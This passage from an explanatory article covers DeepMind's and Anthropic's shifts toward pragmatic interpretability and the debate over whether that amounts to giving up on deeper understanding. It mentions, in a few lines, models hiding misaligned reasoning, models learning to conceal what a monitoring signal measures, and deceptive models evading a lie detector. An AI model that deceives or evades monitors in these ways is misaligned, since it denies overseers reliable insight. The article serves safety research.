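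The team's experience with SAEs influenced this approach. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes spending the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations and not learning much from it. The team learned more once it asked what people could do with SAEs, as in its tests with probes. It still thinks SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody knew to look for.

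Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into readable parts and describing how they interact. According to Lindsey, the team now puts more effort into work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and find root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

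Lindsey gives three reasons why developers need results from interpretability soon. The first is that current safety work needs it, including for catching misaligned behaviour during training and use. The second is that reading a model's text is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The third is the demand for incident investigations. DeepMind's team had instead stressed how little ambitious interpretability work had achieved.

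### Whether this is giving up

One reader of DeepMind's announcement wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up". This critic thinks much of AI safety research no longer tries to solve the whole problem, and sees pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction, though a more principled one than most. The critic also doubts that researchers can plan important discoveries by asking in advance how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years.

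Others replied that they haven't given up, because they think a series of partial measures can substantially reduce the risk. One of them thinks most progress in the world happens this way. The two sides disagree about AI risk as well as about research. Better probes could matter a great deal if early dangerous systems resemble today's models and people can supervise them, but they won't be enough if preventing disaster requires a deep theory of intelligence.

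DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do, because they enjoy that work most. It suggests setting a time limit and then checking whether an idea is useful for anything.

Gao objects that many pragmatic methods will certainly stop working at some point, and that their users are hoping this doesn't happen too soon. A reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* added that pragmatic methods have limited value because using a signal to improve a model makes the model more likely to hide what the signal measures. Deeper understanding might help developers correct a problem at its source, and might be harder for a model to evade. This advantage is still hypothetical because no one understands a large model well enough to test it.

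Another reader of the same essay was doubtful about full understanding but glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were backing different approaches. That seems sensible while nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. A project that needs ten years is worth starting if powerful AI takes fifteen, but a company about to release an agent needs something it can use now.

Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. DeepMind's team describes a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks about lying. It could do extremely well on a benchmark full of such cases and still miss a model that deceives more carefully. The auditing game raised a similar problem, because the SAE's first success looked like access to hidden knowledge until someone tried a search engine. The team advises researchers to compare every method with a simple alternative, keep looking for differences between the task and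 the real goal, and replace the task when it stops tracking that goal.
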